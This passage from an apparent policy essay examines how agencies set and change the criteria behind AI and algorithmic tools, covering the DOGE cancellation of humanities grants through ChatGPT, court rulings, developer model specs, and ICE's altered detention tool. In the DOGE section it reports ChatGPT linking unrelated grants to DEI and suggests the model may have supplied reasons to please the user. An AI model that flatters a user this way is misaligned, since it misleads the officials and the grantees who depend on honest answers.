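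Career experts know the cases, and they often remember why the agency adopted a rule. At Veterans Affairs, such people knew enough to get cancelled services restored. But if they chose the criteria, a handful of experts would be setting goals for everyone else, which is the objection Betz raised about scientists. Experts can also become attached to their own work, and an inspector, for example, may well overrate inspections.

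The people affected by a rule know things that nobody has recorded. An aide can explain that she had to take unpaid leave to complete her supervised hours, and a client can describe what an untrained aide did wrong. But affected people disagree, and the best organised are the easiest to hear. Established hairdressers may support long training requirements partly because these keep out competitors, while people who gave up on entering the trade have no association to represent them. An agency can reduce this problem by inviting a balanced group instead of waiting for volunteers.

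The licensing agency could divide the work so that each group does what it is good at:

| Choice | Who decides | Who helps |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for, and why | The director, within the licensing law | The public, by commenting on a draft |
| What "burdensome" means | The director | Licence holders and clients, who write rival definitions |
| What to measure | The director, from options that staff set out | Career experts, who test each option on known cases |
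| How bad each kind of mistake is | The director | The people who would bear each mistake |
| The threshold that follows from this | An analyst, by calculation | An auditor, who checks the probabilities |
| The wording of the prompt | A named official, who signs it | An engineer, who drafts and tests it |

The director makes nearly all the contested choices here. This gives one person a lot of responsibility, but anyone who objects knows whom to blame, and the director can't blame the software.

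### Policy made through procurement

Engineers decide a great deal in practice, although the table gives them very little to decide. Many of them work for companies. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes US Senator Gary Peters as saying in 2023 that commercial vendors had supplied over half of the AI tools in federal agencies. Experts think the share is even higher in states and cities, which are less able to build their own tools.

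Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that agencies often make policy without noticing when they buy such software. One of their examples is a tool that Wisconsin judges could consult at sentencing, which used gender, among other factors, to estimate how likely a convicted person was to reoffend. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so ignoring gender tends to overstate the risk for women, while including it can give a man a higher risk score than a woman with the same record. Wisconsin's supreme court accepted the use of gender in 2016 because it made the scores more accurate.

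A legislature could reasonably choose either kind of score. But Mulligan and Bamberger found no clear sign that the state had deliberated about gender when it bought or used the tool, according to *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, The Regulatory Review's summary of the article. The evidence suggested that the vendor had made the choice.

If a state official had written a rule about gender in sentencing, people would have expected reasons and a chance to object. Because the choice was built into a product, the state could treat it as an ordinary purchase, and purchasing rules mostly concern things like price and fair competition between bidders. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that handling the choice this way fails two basic requirements of administrative law, that agencies reason transparently and that their important decisions not be arbitrary.

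A small town may have reason to leave these choices to the vendor. It may have no data scientist, while the vendor may have seen the same problem in 50 other towns. The software also won't run without a threshold, so if the town doesn't set one, the vendor has to. The objection is that nobody gave the vendor authority over the town's policy, and voters can't remove the vendor. Its interests may also differ from the town's. For example, a fraud detector that flags many people may look more impressive when the contract comes up for renewal.

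*Procurement As Policy* proposes two remedies. One is "political visibility", which means making the public and the politicians who oversee the agency aware of the policy choices in a system. The other is "contestable design", in which the software shows the settings that involve values and lets people keep revising them. At the licensing agency, the screen could show the director how many times worse the agency considers losing a needed rule than keeping a useless one. If the director lowered that number from 4 to 1, the list would grow from 200 rules to 500. A vendor that fixed the number in the code would hide this choice.

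Building a tool in-house doesn't solve the problem. Lavingia and Fox both worked for the government, and each had to turn a broad political goal into instructions that nobody above him had written. This is why the criteria statement has separate fields for author and authority. A contract can separate the two by requiring the vendor to list every definition, measure and threshold it chose, and by making payment conditional on a named official approving each one.

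### What an elected government may choose

Suppose a new governor campaigned on making it easier to get a licence and tells the agency to use the tool to look for rules that cost applicants too much. Another governor might have campaigned on equality and told the agency to start with the rules that hit low-paid applicants hardest. Experts might prefer a third approach, but choosing between goals like these is a large part of what elections are for. Neither governor misuses the tool by giving it a political aim. A tool with no political aim would still need a definition of "burdensome", and that definition would favour some people over others.

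People tend to notice the politics in a criterion they dislike. A reader who objects to asking whether a grant relates "at all" to DEI can test the objection by imagining an opposite prompt, such as "Could this rule harm equity in any way?", with "equity" undefined and repeal as the default. If that prompt seems acceptable, the reader is objecting to the policy rather than to how anyone used the software, and the policy is a good thing to argue about in an election.

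Winning an election doesn't entitle a government to use any criterion it likes. It gains only the powers of the offices it has won, so it needs legal authority for each use of the tool. It must also disclose the criterion, because voters can't reward or punish a choice they can't see. It must give reasons to the people who lose a grant, a licence or a protection, including those who voted for the other side. A named official must actually make the decision and be free to reject the tool's suggestion. In the humanities grants case, the government fell short on all of these requirements.

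### How DOGE ended the humanities grants

Congress had already set criteria for the NEH, and it made an egalitarian choice about whose culture and scholarship to support. The law that governs the agency authorises support for work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority and tribal communities. It also directs the chair to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented.

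Congress also assigned grant decisions to the chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The chair makes the grants after hearing from a council of private citizens with expertise in the humanities. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs had followed the council's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time. In about two decades at the agency, he could remember only "a couple" of cancelled grants, and those grantees had broken the terms of their awards.

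Fox and Cavanaugh were in their twenties and had never worked in government or managed grants. McMahon writes that Fox had begun sorting his keyword search results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants" before the pair first met the NEH's leaders, and that he admitted these labels were subjective. He then used ChatGPT on the grants that staff had marked "N/A".

ChatGPT connected DEI with almost anything:

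| What the grant was for | ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI |
|---|---|
| A whaling museum's new pavilion, with a full-size whale skeleton | It would create an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Restoring the oldest building in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion |
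| A scholarly edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| A reading group on philosophy and literature in Texas | It encourages people to exchange ideas and think critically |

Some of these answers seem to depend on word choice. The whaling museum had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience, and ChatGPT apparently treated the word as a sign of the policy, though applicants for public money often use it.

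Other answers were less absurd but more troubling. One grant would have paid for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences in several wars, and ChatGPT answered yes because the project would recognise their contributions. Another would have introduced veterans and serving troops to war literature, with separate forums for other people in West Texas, and ChatGPT answered no, explaining that the project "focuses on veterans".

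McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. Research on sycophancy makes this plausible, but she cites no test of it in her ruling. Running the same descriptions with a neutral prompt could test it. The phrase "at all" and the missing definition may alone explain most of the bad answers.

On 31 March 2025, Fox told Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. When McDonald asked them on 1 April to spare some grants, he added, "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox sent the cancellation letters himself, from an address outside the agency's official email system. They carried McDonald's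 typed signature, which McDonald hadn't put there.

The final lists named about 1,477 grants to cancel. Only about 40 awards from the Biden years survived, many of them archives such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants because either NEH staff or ChatGPT had recorded a supposed link to DEI. It cancelled the rest because they dated from President Biden's term. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but he couldn't explain why some grants were on the list to keep and others were not. He also said he didn't consider AI an appropriate way to choose which grants to cancel.

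### What the court decided

McMahon ruled that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants, regardless of whether it used AI. Congress had given the power over grants to the NEH's chair and none to DOGE. The president had ordered DOGE's teams to advise the heads of agencies, and the government had assured the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". But McMahon found that DOGE had made the decisions at the NEH. A president can't use an order to transfer a power that Congress gave to someone else, so the cancellations would have been unlawful even if the selection criterion had been flawless.

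On free speech, the government relied on cases in which the Supreme Court had let it fund some activities and not others, including *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), which upheld rules against using federal family-planning money for abortion counselling. McMahon replied that Congress itself had written the restriction behind those rules, whereas it had never barred the NEH from funding work related to DEI and had encouraged some of it. She held that NEH grants pay for scholars' own speech, and that the government had cancelled the grants because it disliked the views it saw in them or associated them with the previous president. She also held that DOGE had violated equal protection by using race, sex, religion and similar traits to choose which grants to cancel.

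Two employees could have broken the law in all of these ways without AI. AI became a legal issue mainly because the government tried to blame it. McMahon wrote that when the government adopts a tool's classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She noted that neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning. Better review would have changed which answers DOGE adopted, but DOGE would still have been responsible for them.

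The ruling is narrow. McMahon did not forbid agencies to use language models, or require them to publish their prompts or define the words in them. She accepted that a new administration may set different priorities for future grants, as long as it follows the NEH's statute and the Constitution. An administration that wanted fewer grants on diversity could ask Congress to change the statute.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations but did not order it to pay out the money. By the end of June the NEH had begun restoring grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government appealed on 6 July 2026 to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still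 listed the case as ongoing in late August. The Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* covers a separate appeal that ACLS, the federation of scholarly societies, had filed a year before the government's, after McMahon dismissed some of its claims.

The appeal could succeed without a ruling on AI. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that many disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly hears claims for money owed by the government. McMahon held that those orders don't cover claims based on the Constitution or on a lack of authority. If the appeals court disagrees, it could send the grantees to that court without considering her view that a tool's labels are the government's own. Even if it upholds her ruling, judges outside the Second Circuit won't have to follow its decision.

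### The duty to give reasons

McMahon didn't decide whether the government had given adequate reasons for the cancellations. That question falls under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The question may matter more to anyone using AI to cut rules than the ones she did decide, because most regulations don't involve free speech and the official who repeals them usually has the power to do so.

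The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Under President Carter, the US transport department had ordered carmakers to install either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. Under President Reagan, the road safety agency dropped the requirement before it took effect. Carmakers planned to equip almost all their cars with automatic belts that people could detach, and the agency said it could no longer be confident that the rule would save many lives.

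The Supreme Court held that an agency has to justify repealing a rule much as it has to justify adopting one. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags once it doubted the automatic belts. Five also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly, because it hadn't considered that an automatic belt, unlike an ordinary one, stays on until someone detaches it, so inertia would favour safety.

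Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how they support its decision. It acts arbitrarily if, among other things, it has "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". If HUD repealed a smoke alarm standard for rented homes because SweetREX had flagged it as an undue burden on landlords, a court would probably want to know what HUD had learned about fires and whether it had considered a cheaper alarm. A model given only the rule and its statute can't provide that evidence, but it can write a fluent explanation that makes the missing evidence easier to overlook.

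An agency's stated reasons must also be its real ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected as contrived the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. It said that agencies must offer "genuine justifications" that courts and the public can examine. So if HUD repeals a rule simply because the tool flagged it, a lawyer can't fix the problem by writing a better reason afterwards. It would be different if the tool only drew attention to the rule and officials then studied it and found good grounds for repeal. One test is whether officials would have kept the rule if their study hadn't found those grounds.

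To judge this, a court needs to see how the agency made its decision. In the humanities case, the government first produced 27 documents as the complete record. McMahon found in December 2025 that they didn't show how the grants had been selected, and that she couldn't apply the *State Farm* test without this information. She ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence of the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. She took the record to include everything decision-makers had considered "directly or indirectly". On that view, an agency that relies on a tool's output should expect to hand over the prompt too. Agencies will probably resist this for drafts, and other judges may agree with them.

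A new government may still change course. In a partial dissent in *State Farm*, Justice Rehnquist wrote that a change of administration is "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its rules. The government quoted him in the humanities case. McMahon answered that Rehnquist's opinion isn't binding and that he had also required the agency to stay within the bounds Congress set. In a 2009 case about swearing on television, a majority of the Supreme Court held that an agency needn't prove its new policy better than the old one, but must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. A deregulatory government may therefore give more weight to landlords' costs than its predecessor did, and an egalitarian one may give more weight to the safety of poor tenants, but both must still find out what effect the smoke alarms have.

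The duty protects some people better than others. The Supreme Court's emergency orders may keep many grantees from bringing claims under the Administrative Procedure Act in the ordinary federal courts, and the Court of Federal Claims has no general power to order an agency to undo a decision. The court in McMahon left those claims undecided for this reason. People who challenge the repeal of a regulation don't face the same obstacle, because a regulation isn't a contract or a grant. An auditor of a tool for cancelling grants or contracts should therefore be especially careful to check the reasons beforehand, since a court may never do so.

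### What developers tell their models to do

When nobody defines a criterion, the language model has to interpret it, and its interpretation depends partly on its developer. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec, first published in 2024. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both companies revise these documents, so an auditor should read the version that applied when the agency ran its tool.

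The two companies ask for much the same thing on contested questions. OpenAI wants its models to take an objective point of view by default, describe the main positions fairly and have no agenda of their own. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. It wants Claude to use neutral rather than loaded words and generally not to volunteer opinions on heated political issues. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so. Anthropic's distinction is close to the two-reviewer test, but the model has to apply it case by case as it works.

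The customer can change many of these defaults. OpenAI ranks its own rules above instructions from developers (the businesses and agencies that build on its models), and developers' instructions above users'. Anthropic asks Claude to treat such customers, which it calls operators, much like a fairly trusted employer. Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, even an unstated one, but should be more suspicious the more harm it could do. An agency can therefore normally tell either company's models to flag rules that cost businesses more than $500, or rules that fall hardest on low-paid workers.

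That is reasonable if elected governments may choose their own criteria and the person typing has the authority to set them. The model usually can't check that authority. Fox's question about DEI could have come from a graduate student cataloguing grants, and nothing in it showed that the answers would help end more than a thousand of them.

Both companies also want their models to be open about problems with a task. Anthropic wants Claude to act like a conscientious professional who points out when a plan seems mistaken but leaves the decision to the client. OpenAI asks its models to weigh the downsides of a wrong guess against those of stopping to ask. But it also wants them to return answers in exactly the requested form when another program will read the output. Programmers need this, but it can leave no room for a warning. Fox's limit of 120 characters is about 20 words, which would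 have left a model little room to answer the question and also mention the missing definition.

Before an agency runs any cases, it can give the model the draft criteria and ask which words two reasonable people might read differently. For "DEI", a current model would very likely list several definitions, and a named official could pick one. During the run, the agency can allow the answer "cannot tell" and add a field for any assumptions the model made. Staff should use these responses only to find cases worth reading.

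Agencies shouldn't rely too heavily on the developers' rules. If a model is told to be even-handed on contested questions, someone must decide which questions are contested. Here a private company decides, much as the vendor did in Wisconsin. The company has at least published its rules, but they describe how it wants the model to behave. In the tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, changing a single political term could still reverse the side some models took. An agency that writes its own definition of neutrality depends less on the developer's and can test whether the model follows it.

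## What to do when the people in charge change

The licensing agency's director has the authority to define "burdensome" only while holding the job, but the prompt and the list it produced stay on the agency's computers after the director leaves. A tool's principal is the person or body on whose authority it acts. A change of principal can go wrong in two ways.

The tool may keep applying the old principal's policy, usually because nobody thinks to check its selection criteria. Suppose a new governor wins an election after several home-care clients are injured, and appoints a director who promises safer care. If staff keep running last year's prompt, the agency will keep listing safety training requirements for repeal.

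Someone may also replace the criteria but keep the tool's name and technical look, so that people think it still does the same job. This is harder to catch because whoever made the change could have announced it and didn't.

### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people whom the government wants to deport. The law requires ICE to detain some of them, but it can release others while an immigration court considers their case, with or without a bond (money they lose if they don't turn up). In 2012 ICE started using a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers make these decisions. The tool combines database records with answers from an interview, and rates each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high. At first it could recommend release, detention with a bond, detention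 without a bond, or a decision by a supervisor. A supervisor had the final say in every case.

Koulish and Evans (2021) report in *Punishing with Impunity* that the government meant ICE's tool to reduce detention by reserving detention for people who posed a risk. The two law scholars went to court to get the records they studied. Even in the early records, up to December 2013, only 1.2 percent of about 170,000 people were rated low on both counts. ICE could also change the points for each offence, the cut-offs between ratings and the recommendation for each pair of ratings. Koulish and Evans count 19 changes between 2012 and 2016.

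In 2015, under President Obama, ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend a bond. On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed its ability to recommend release. An auditor who checked the tool only after elections would have missed the first change.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effects of the 2017 change. ICE had also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so it recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Hausman compared decisions just before and just after 5 June. The people ICE arrested are unlikely to have changed overnight, so a sudden change in the results probably came from the software. The chance of release, with or without a bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent.

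Officers could still have released as many people as before by overruling the tool, but they overruled it only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. Even before the change, officers had rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release someone and almost none of its recommendations to detain.

The fall was much steeper in New York, as Judge Hellerstein set out in *Velesaca v. Wolf* in 2020. Hausman had prepared the figures for the people suing ICE.

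| ICE's New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released | 16% | Under 2% |
| All cases: given a bond | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| Rated low on both counts: released | 40% | 3% |
| Rated low on both counts: given a bond | 7% | 1% |
| Rated low on both counts: detained without a bond | 53% | 96% |

The software can't be the only cause of the drop in New York. It roughly halved releases nationwide, but the New York office went from releasing 29 percent of people to releasing fewer than 2 percent, so the office seems to have had its own policy.

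ICE's best defence is that voters knew what the president wanted. Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention* quotes a statement from the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, saying it had removed the "release" recommendation to match an executive order on immigration. President Trump signed the order soon after taking office, and it called for an end to "catch and release", as ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* notes. But the change to the tool became widely known only when Reuters reported it a year later.

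Even after the tool could no longer recommend release, the name "risk assessment" still suggested that officers detained someone because of facts about that person. When ICE had to defend itself in New York, the government argued that it still decided individually whether to release each person, and cited the fact that supervisors used "a computerized risk assessment tool" before deciding.

### What the New York lawsuit achieved

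Both sides in the New York case agreed that the law requires an individual decision about each person. They disagreed about whether the office had a policy of releasing nobody. ICE denied that it did, pointing out that most of the people it arrested in 2019 had a criminal conviction or pending charges, and that more people nationwide were missing their hearings. Judge Hellerstein replied that ICE hadn't shown a marked change in either around 2017, when releases fell sharply. He found that the plaintiffs could probably prove the policy existed, and in March 2020 he ordered the office to treat people no more strictly than it had before 6 June 2017.

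An order like that depends on good records, because nobody can return to an earlier practice without knowing what it was. The order also bound the head of the office "and all successors", so a change of personnel would not end it.

The practice continued anyway. ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* reports that, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, an ICE official revealed that the agency had kept using the altered tool. In 2022 ICE agreed in a settlement to consider release in every covered case, write down its assessments and train its officers. In August 2025 Hellerstein found that the agency had not complied. Newsday reports that since the settlement the office had released 0.8 percent of people and set a bond for another 0.4 percent, even less than before.

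Nearly all of those three years fell under President Biden, who had promised a more humane approach. So New York had both kinds of failure. ICE silently replaced the criteria under one president, and the accompanying practice continued under the next. It is unclear whether ICE ever restored the tool's release option, but restoring it might not have changed much in New York on its own.

Koulish and Evans had warned the Biden administration about this in 2021. They argue that officers had already defeated President Obama's attempt to limit detention. The tool's designers judged it partly by how often officers disagreed with its recommendations, and then adjusted it to match the officers' decisions. Some of those officers may have had information about a case that the tool lacked. But nobody outside ICE had checked the ratings against who later absconded or committed a crime, so the disagreements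 couldn't show whether the officers' decisions were better than the tool's recommendations.

The settlement was also hard to enforce because it told ICE to consider release without saying what that meant in practice. After the 2025 ruling, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers told City Limits, "What compliance looks like isn't clear." A written criterion would have given the court something to check.

In mid-2025 the government openly made a much broader change to detention policy. It announced a new reading of the law under which anyone who had entered the country without inspection must stay in detention with no chance of bond. The federal appeals court for New York rejected this reading in April 2026, though other appeals courts disagreed (The Washington Times, 2026). By September hundreds of federal judges had ruled against the policy, and the Supreme Court seemed likely to have the final say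 (Villagran, 2026, *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*).

Announcing the policy didn't make it milder, and it affected far more people than the change to the tool. But judges could consider right away whether it was lawful, and an appeals court ruled in less than a year. For the unannounced policy in New York, the judge first had to decide whether it existed, and it lasted almost three years before a court ordered it to stop.

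### A rule that would have bound the next government

Some criteria are designed to outlast the people in charge. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of President Trump's first term, the US health department (HHS) issued the expiry rule that it had supported with its text analysis of unedited regulations. The rule would have put expiry dates on about 18,000 regulations, according to DLA Piper's *Fading into the sunset* (2022). HHS would have had to review most of its rules within five years and then every ten years, and any it missed would have lapsed automatically, according to the law blog Daily Intake (2022).

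Under the rule, regulations would expire by default unless staff reviewed them, whether or not anyone had judged them bad. Reviewing 18,000 regulations in five years means 3,600 a year, or about 14 every working day. Even if staff had reviewed related regulations together, the next government would have had to spend a lot of time on reviews it hadn't chosen, or let protections lapse without anyone deciding that they should.

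There was a serious argument for the rule. A 1980 law already tells agencies to review many of their regulations, but an agency can easily ignore a deadline without consequences. Still, HHS could have chosen a milder consequence, such as having to publish a list of overdue reviews. And a government that has lost an election is badly placed to impose such a workload, because it won't have to do the work.

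Santa Clara County in California and others sued over the rule in March 2021. HHS postponed it, proposed in October 2021 to withdraw it, invited comments, and withdrew it in May 2022 (HHS, 2022). The department had concluded that the original analysis was inaccurate and had understated the resources the reviews would take. It also found what it called "legal defects" in the rule (Coalition for Healthcare Communication, *HHS Formally Withdraws SUNSET Final Rule*, 2022).

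It took 16 months to get rid of a rule that had never come into force, while ICE could switch off a recommendation in a day. The difference was due to procedure rather than importance. Agencies generally have to change a regulation in public, giving reasons and taking comments, but ICE treated its change as a software adjustment.

### A tool that the next government took down

Under President Biden, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality built the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool, a map of disadvantaged communities with public criteria. According to NOAA's *Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool*, an area qualified if it met the thresholds in at least one of eight categories of burden, such as housing, health or legacy pollution, or if it was on the land of a federally recognised tribe. The administration used the map to direct 40 percent of federal climate and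 clean energy investment, according to the Bullard Center's *Canary in a Coal Mine*.

The council released a second version in December 2024. On 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump returned to office, the White House ended public access to it.

The new government rejected the policy behind the map and openly took the map down. A government may stop using its predecessor's criteria unless a law requires them. But this one didn't need to take down the record as well. A town that had received or applied for money because of the map might still have to show why it qualified.

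Beamer's *Canary in a Coal Mine* reports that data scientists had a working copy online within two days. Environmental groups also sued to have this and other online tools restored (Gustin, *Environmental Groups Sue the Trump Administration to Restore Web Tools*). Public Environmental Data Partners' *Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool* is an unchanged copy of the second version. The volunteers behind *CEJST Tool* (2025), a separate copy of the code, hope to improve it gradually. That is a reasonable aim, but it could one day produce a map that has the federal tool's name but uses criteria no federal official has approved. A new name or a clear version number would prevent the confusion.

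### A number that governments change in the open

US agencies often have to compare the costs of a regulation now with its benefits decades later. They use a discount rate, which is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. A benefit B that arrives in t years, at a discount rate of r, has a present value of

B / (1 + r)^t

At 2 percent, 1.02 multiplied by itself 50 times is about 2.69, so a benefit of $1 billion in 50 years is worth $1 billion / 2.69, or about $372 million, today. Higher rates shrink it quickly:

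| Discount rate | Value today of $1 billion in 50 years | Worth paying $300 million for now? | Worth paying $100 million for now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $372 million | Yes | Yes |
| 3% | $228 million | No | Yes |
| 7% | $34 million | No | No |

The discount rate can determine whether a rule about climate change or nuclear waste looks worthwhile, even when everyone agrees about the rule's effects. Choosing the rate is partly technical, because economists can measure the returns people accept when they save and invest. But it also depends on how much a government should care about people who aren't born yet, which is a question of values.

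In 2003 OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to use two discount rates, 3 percent and 7 percent. The lower rate reflects how people value consumption over time, and the higher one reflects the return on investment. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, in November 2023, under President Biden, OMB replaced both with a default of 2 percent, which gradually falls to 1.1 percent for effects in the far future. In early 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 guidance and bring back the 2003 version, so 3 and 7 percent apply again.

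Economists still disagree about which version is better. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, thinks that newer research justifies a revision, with some caveats (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports a legal objection as well, that the order conflicts with the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which sets requirements for OMB's guidance.

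Both governments made the change publicly, so anyone who dislikes 2 percent or 7 percent can put another number into the formula and see which regulations would come out differently. The documents also specify exactly what replaces what. When Vought (2025) changed OMB's separate guidance on federal programmes in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, he named the version he was revoking, the 1992 version he was reinstating and one recent appendix that would stay in use.

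OMB (2023) also planned for later changes. It promised a new estimate of the rate every three years. If the rate changed after an agency had submitted a proposed regulation, the agency could generally keep using the rate in force on the day OMB received the proposal. ICE's tool likewise needed a published, dated value and a rule for pending cases.

### When people have relied on the old policy

In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a case about swearing on television, the Supreme Court told agencies to acknowledge a change of policy and give reasons for it. It also held that an agency must explain itself more fully when the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or when people have relied heavily on the old policy.

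The Supreme Court applied this in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Since 2012, a programme called DACA had allowed about 700,000 people who came to the country illegally as children to stay and work. The department decided in 2017 to end it. Everyone in the case agreed that the department could do so, but five of the nine justices held that it had acted arbitrarily. It had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending benefits such as work permits. It had also ignored what people had done because of the programme, such as starting degrees and careers and buying homes.

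The government replied that nobody should have relied on DACA, because it granted protection for only two years at a time and the department had always said that it gave no legal rights. The Court answered that these points might weaken people's reliance, but the department still had to consider it. The department could then have decided that other interests mattered more, or given people longer to adjust.

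An expiry date on a criterion helps a new principal, because people who knew that a policy would end in December have less reason to complain when it does. Some of them will still have made plans that depend on the policy.

### A handover at the licensing agency

Suppose the old director's tool flagged 150 of the agency's 1,000 rules as burdensome. The agency has repealed 30 of them, including the rule requiring 60 supervised hours for home-care aides, and has yet to decide on the other 120. Since the repeal, 400 new aides have started visiting clients alone. The new director, who promised safer care, could take six steps.

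1. Decide on the first day whether the tool keeps running. If the agency stops looking for burdensome rules, some useless ones will survive a few weeks longer, which does little harm. The director can suspend that search and let the search for broken cross-references continue. A tool that gives sick patients places in a care programme is different, because stopping it could leave them without help. It should keep running on the old criteria for a short, fixed period while the new principal reads them.

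2. Re-authorise each policy criterion by name. The director reads every criteria statement and signs it, changes it or drops it. A memo that says "all existing tools remain in use" isn't enough, because the person signing it may have no idea what the tools look for. Here the director keeps the count of hours and fees but adds injuries to clients, which the old definition left out.

3. Run the pending cases again. The 120 waiting rules need a fresh result under the new definition. So do the 850 rules that the tool never flagged, since the new definition might catch some of them. People's applications may call for a different approach. Someone who applied for a grant under last year's criteria has a fair claim to a decision under them, which is how OMB treated regulations already in progress.

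4. Review the decisions that the agency has already made. The 30 repealed rules don't come back when the director edits a prompt. To restore one, the agency has to adopt it again, with reasons and a chance for the public to comment.

5. Keep the old version. That means the prompt, the model version, the lists, the reviewers' reasons and the dates of every change, somewhere the public can find them. Much of what outsiders know about ICE's early scoring comes from an archive that accompanies Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, and the two scholars had to fight for the documents.

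6. Set a new expiry date and say what happens when it passes. At the licensing agency, an expired criterion should stop producing flags and leave the rulebook alone. HHS's rule did the opposite, since a missed deadline would have removed the regulation itself. OMB chose something milder for its discount rate, which was to stay valid until a new one replaced it. That suits a number that agencies can't work without, but it would let a forgotten prompt run for years.

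The fourth step is the hardest because of the 400 aides. If the director restores the supervised hours for everyone immediately, the aides will have to stop working alone until they complete a combined 24,000 hours of supervised practice, and their clients may go without visits. If the director exempts them all, hundreds of clients will depend on aides who lack training the agency now considers necessary. A compromise would let the aides keep working but require them to finish the hours within six months, starting with those who visit the frailest clients.

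*Fox* and *Regents* apply to federal agencies, and a state agency has to follow its own state's law, but the questions they raise are good ones for any agency. The director should find out what the aides and clients have done because of the repeal, consider the compromise, and explain the choice, but doesn't have to decide in the aides' favor.

The director should also think about people who relied on the rule before the old director repealed it. Some families may have hired an aide believing that the agency required supervised practice. If the old director never considered them, the repeal had the same fault the Supreme Court found in *Regents*.

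### Should criteria be easy to change?

If every criterion took 16 months to change, as HHS's expiry rule did, a government elected for four years would spend a third of its term applying its predecessor's policy, and the election would have less effect than voters could reasonably expect. Slow procedures also delay corrections. People who lose their benefits because of an error in a prompt should not have to wait 16 months for it to be fixed.

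Criteria that are easy to change are also easy to abuse. ICE's tool could affect thousands of people's liberty, and officials changed it at least 19 times without a public procedure. Frequent changes cause problems even when officials make them openly and honestly. OMB's discount rates for regulations stayed the same for 20 years and then changed twice in about 15 months, less time than an agency may need to write a major regulation.

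The two sides want different things from the procedure, but an agency can give each much of what it wants. The ICE change was so troubling mainly because nobody announced it. An agency could let a new principal change a criterion within days if a named official signs the change and publishes the old text, the new text and a reason before it takes effect. It could add a waiting period only where a mistake would be hard to undo. A change that gives staff more rules to read can start at once, while one that could put people in detention or end their grants should wait for comments.

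A new government may see even this as obstruction, particularly if its predecessor made the opposite change overnight. The answer is to apply the same conditions to loosening a criterion as to tightening it. That won't satisfy a government that has to wait when its predecessor didn't, and the first government to accept the conditions makes a real sacrifice.

Officials can also ignore a duty to publish, as the New York office ignored its settlement, so an auditor needs a way to notice unannounced changes. One method is to run a fixed set of about 50 invented cases through the tool every month. Apart from the small differences a language model produces between runs, the results should change only when a signed change explains the difference. With ICE's tool, an invented person who scored low on both counts and was recommended for release in May 2017 would have received a different recommendation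 in June.

The auditor should also track how often real cases end in each outcome. The invented cases test only the software, and in New York much of the change seems to have come from the people using it.

### What staff and vendors owe each principal

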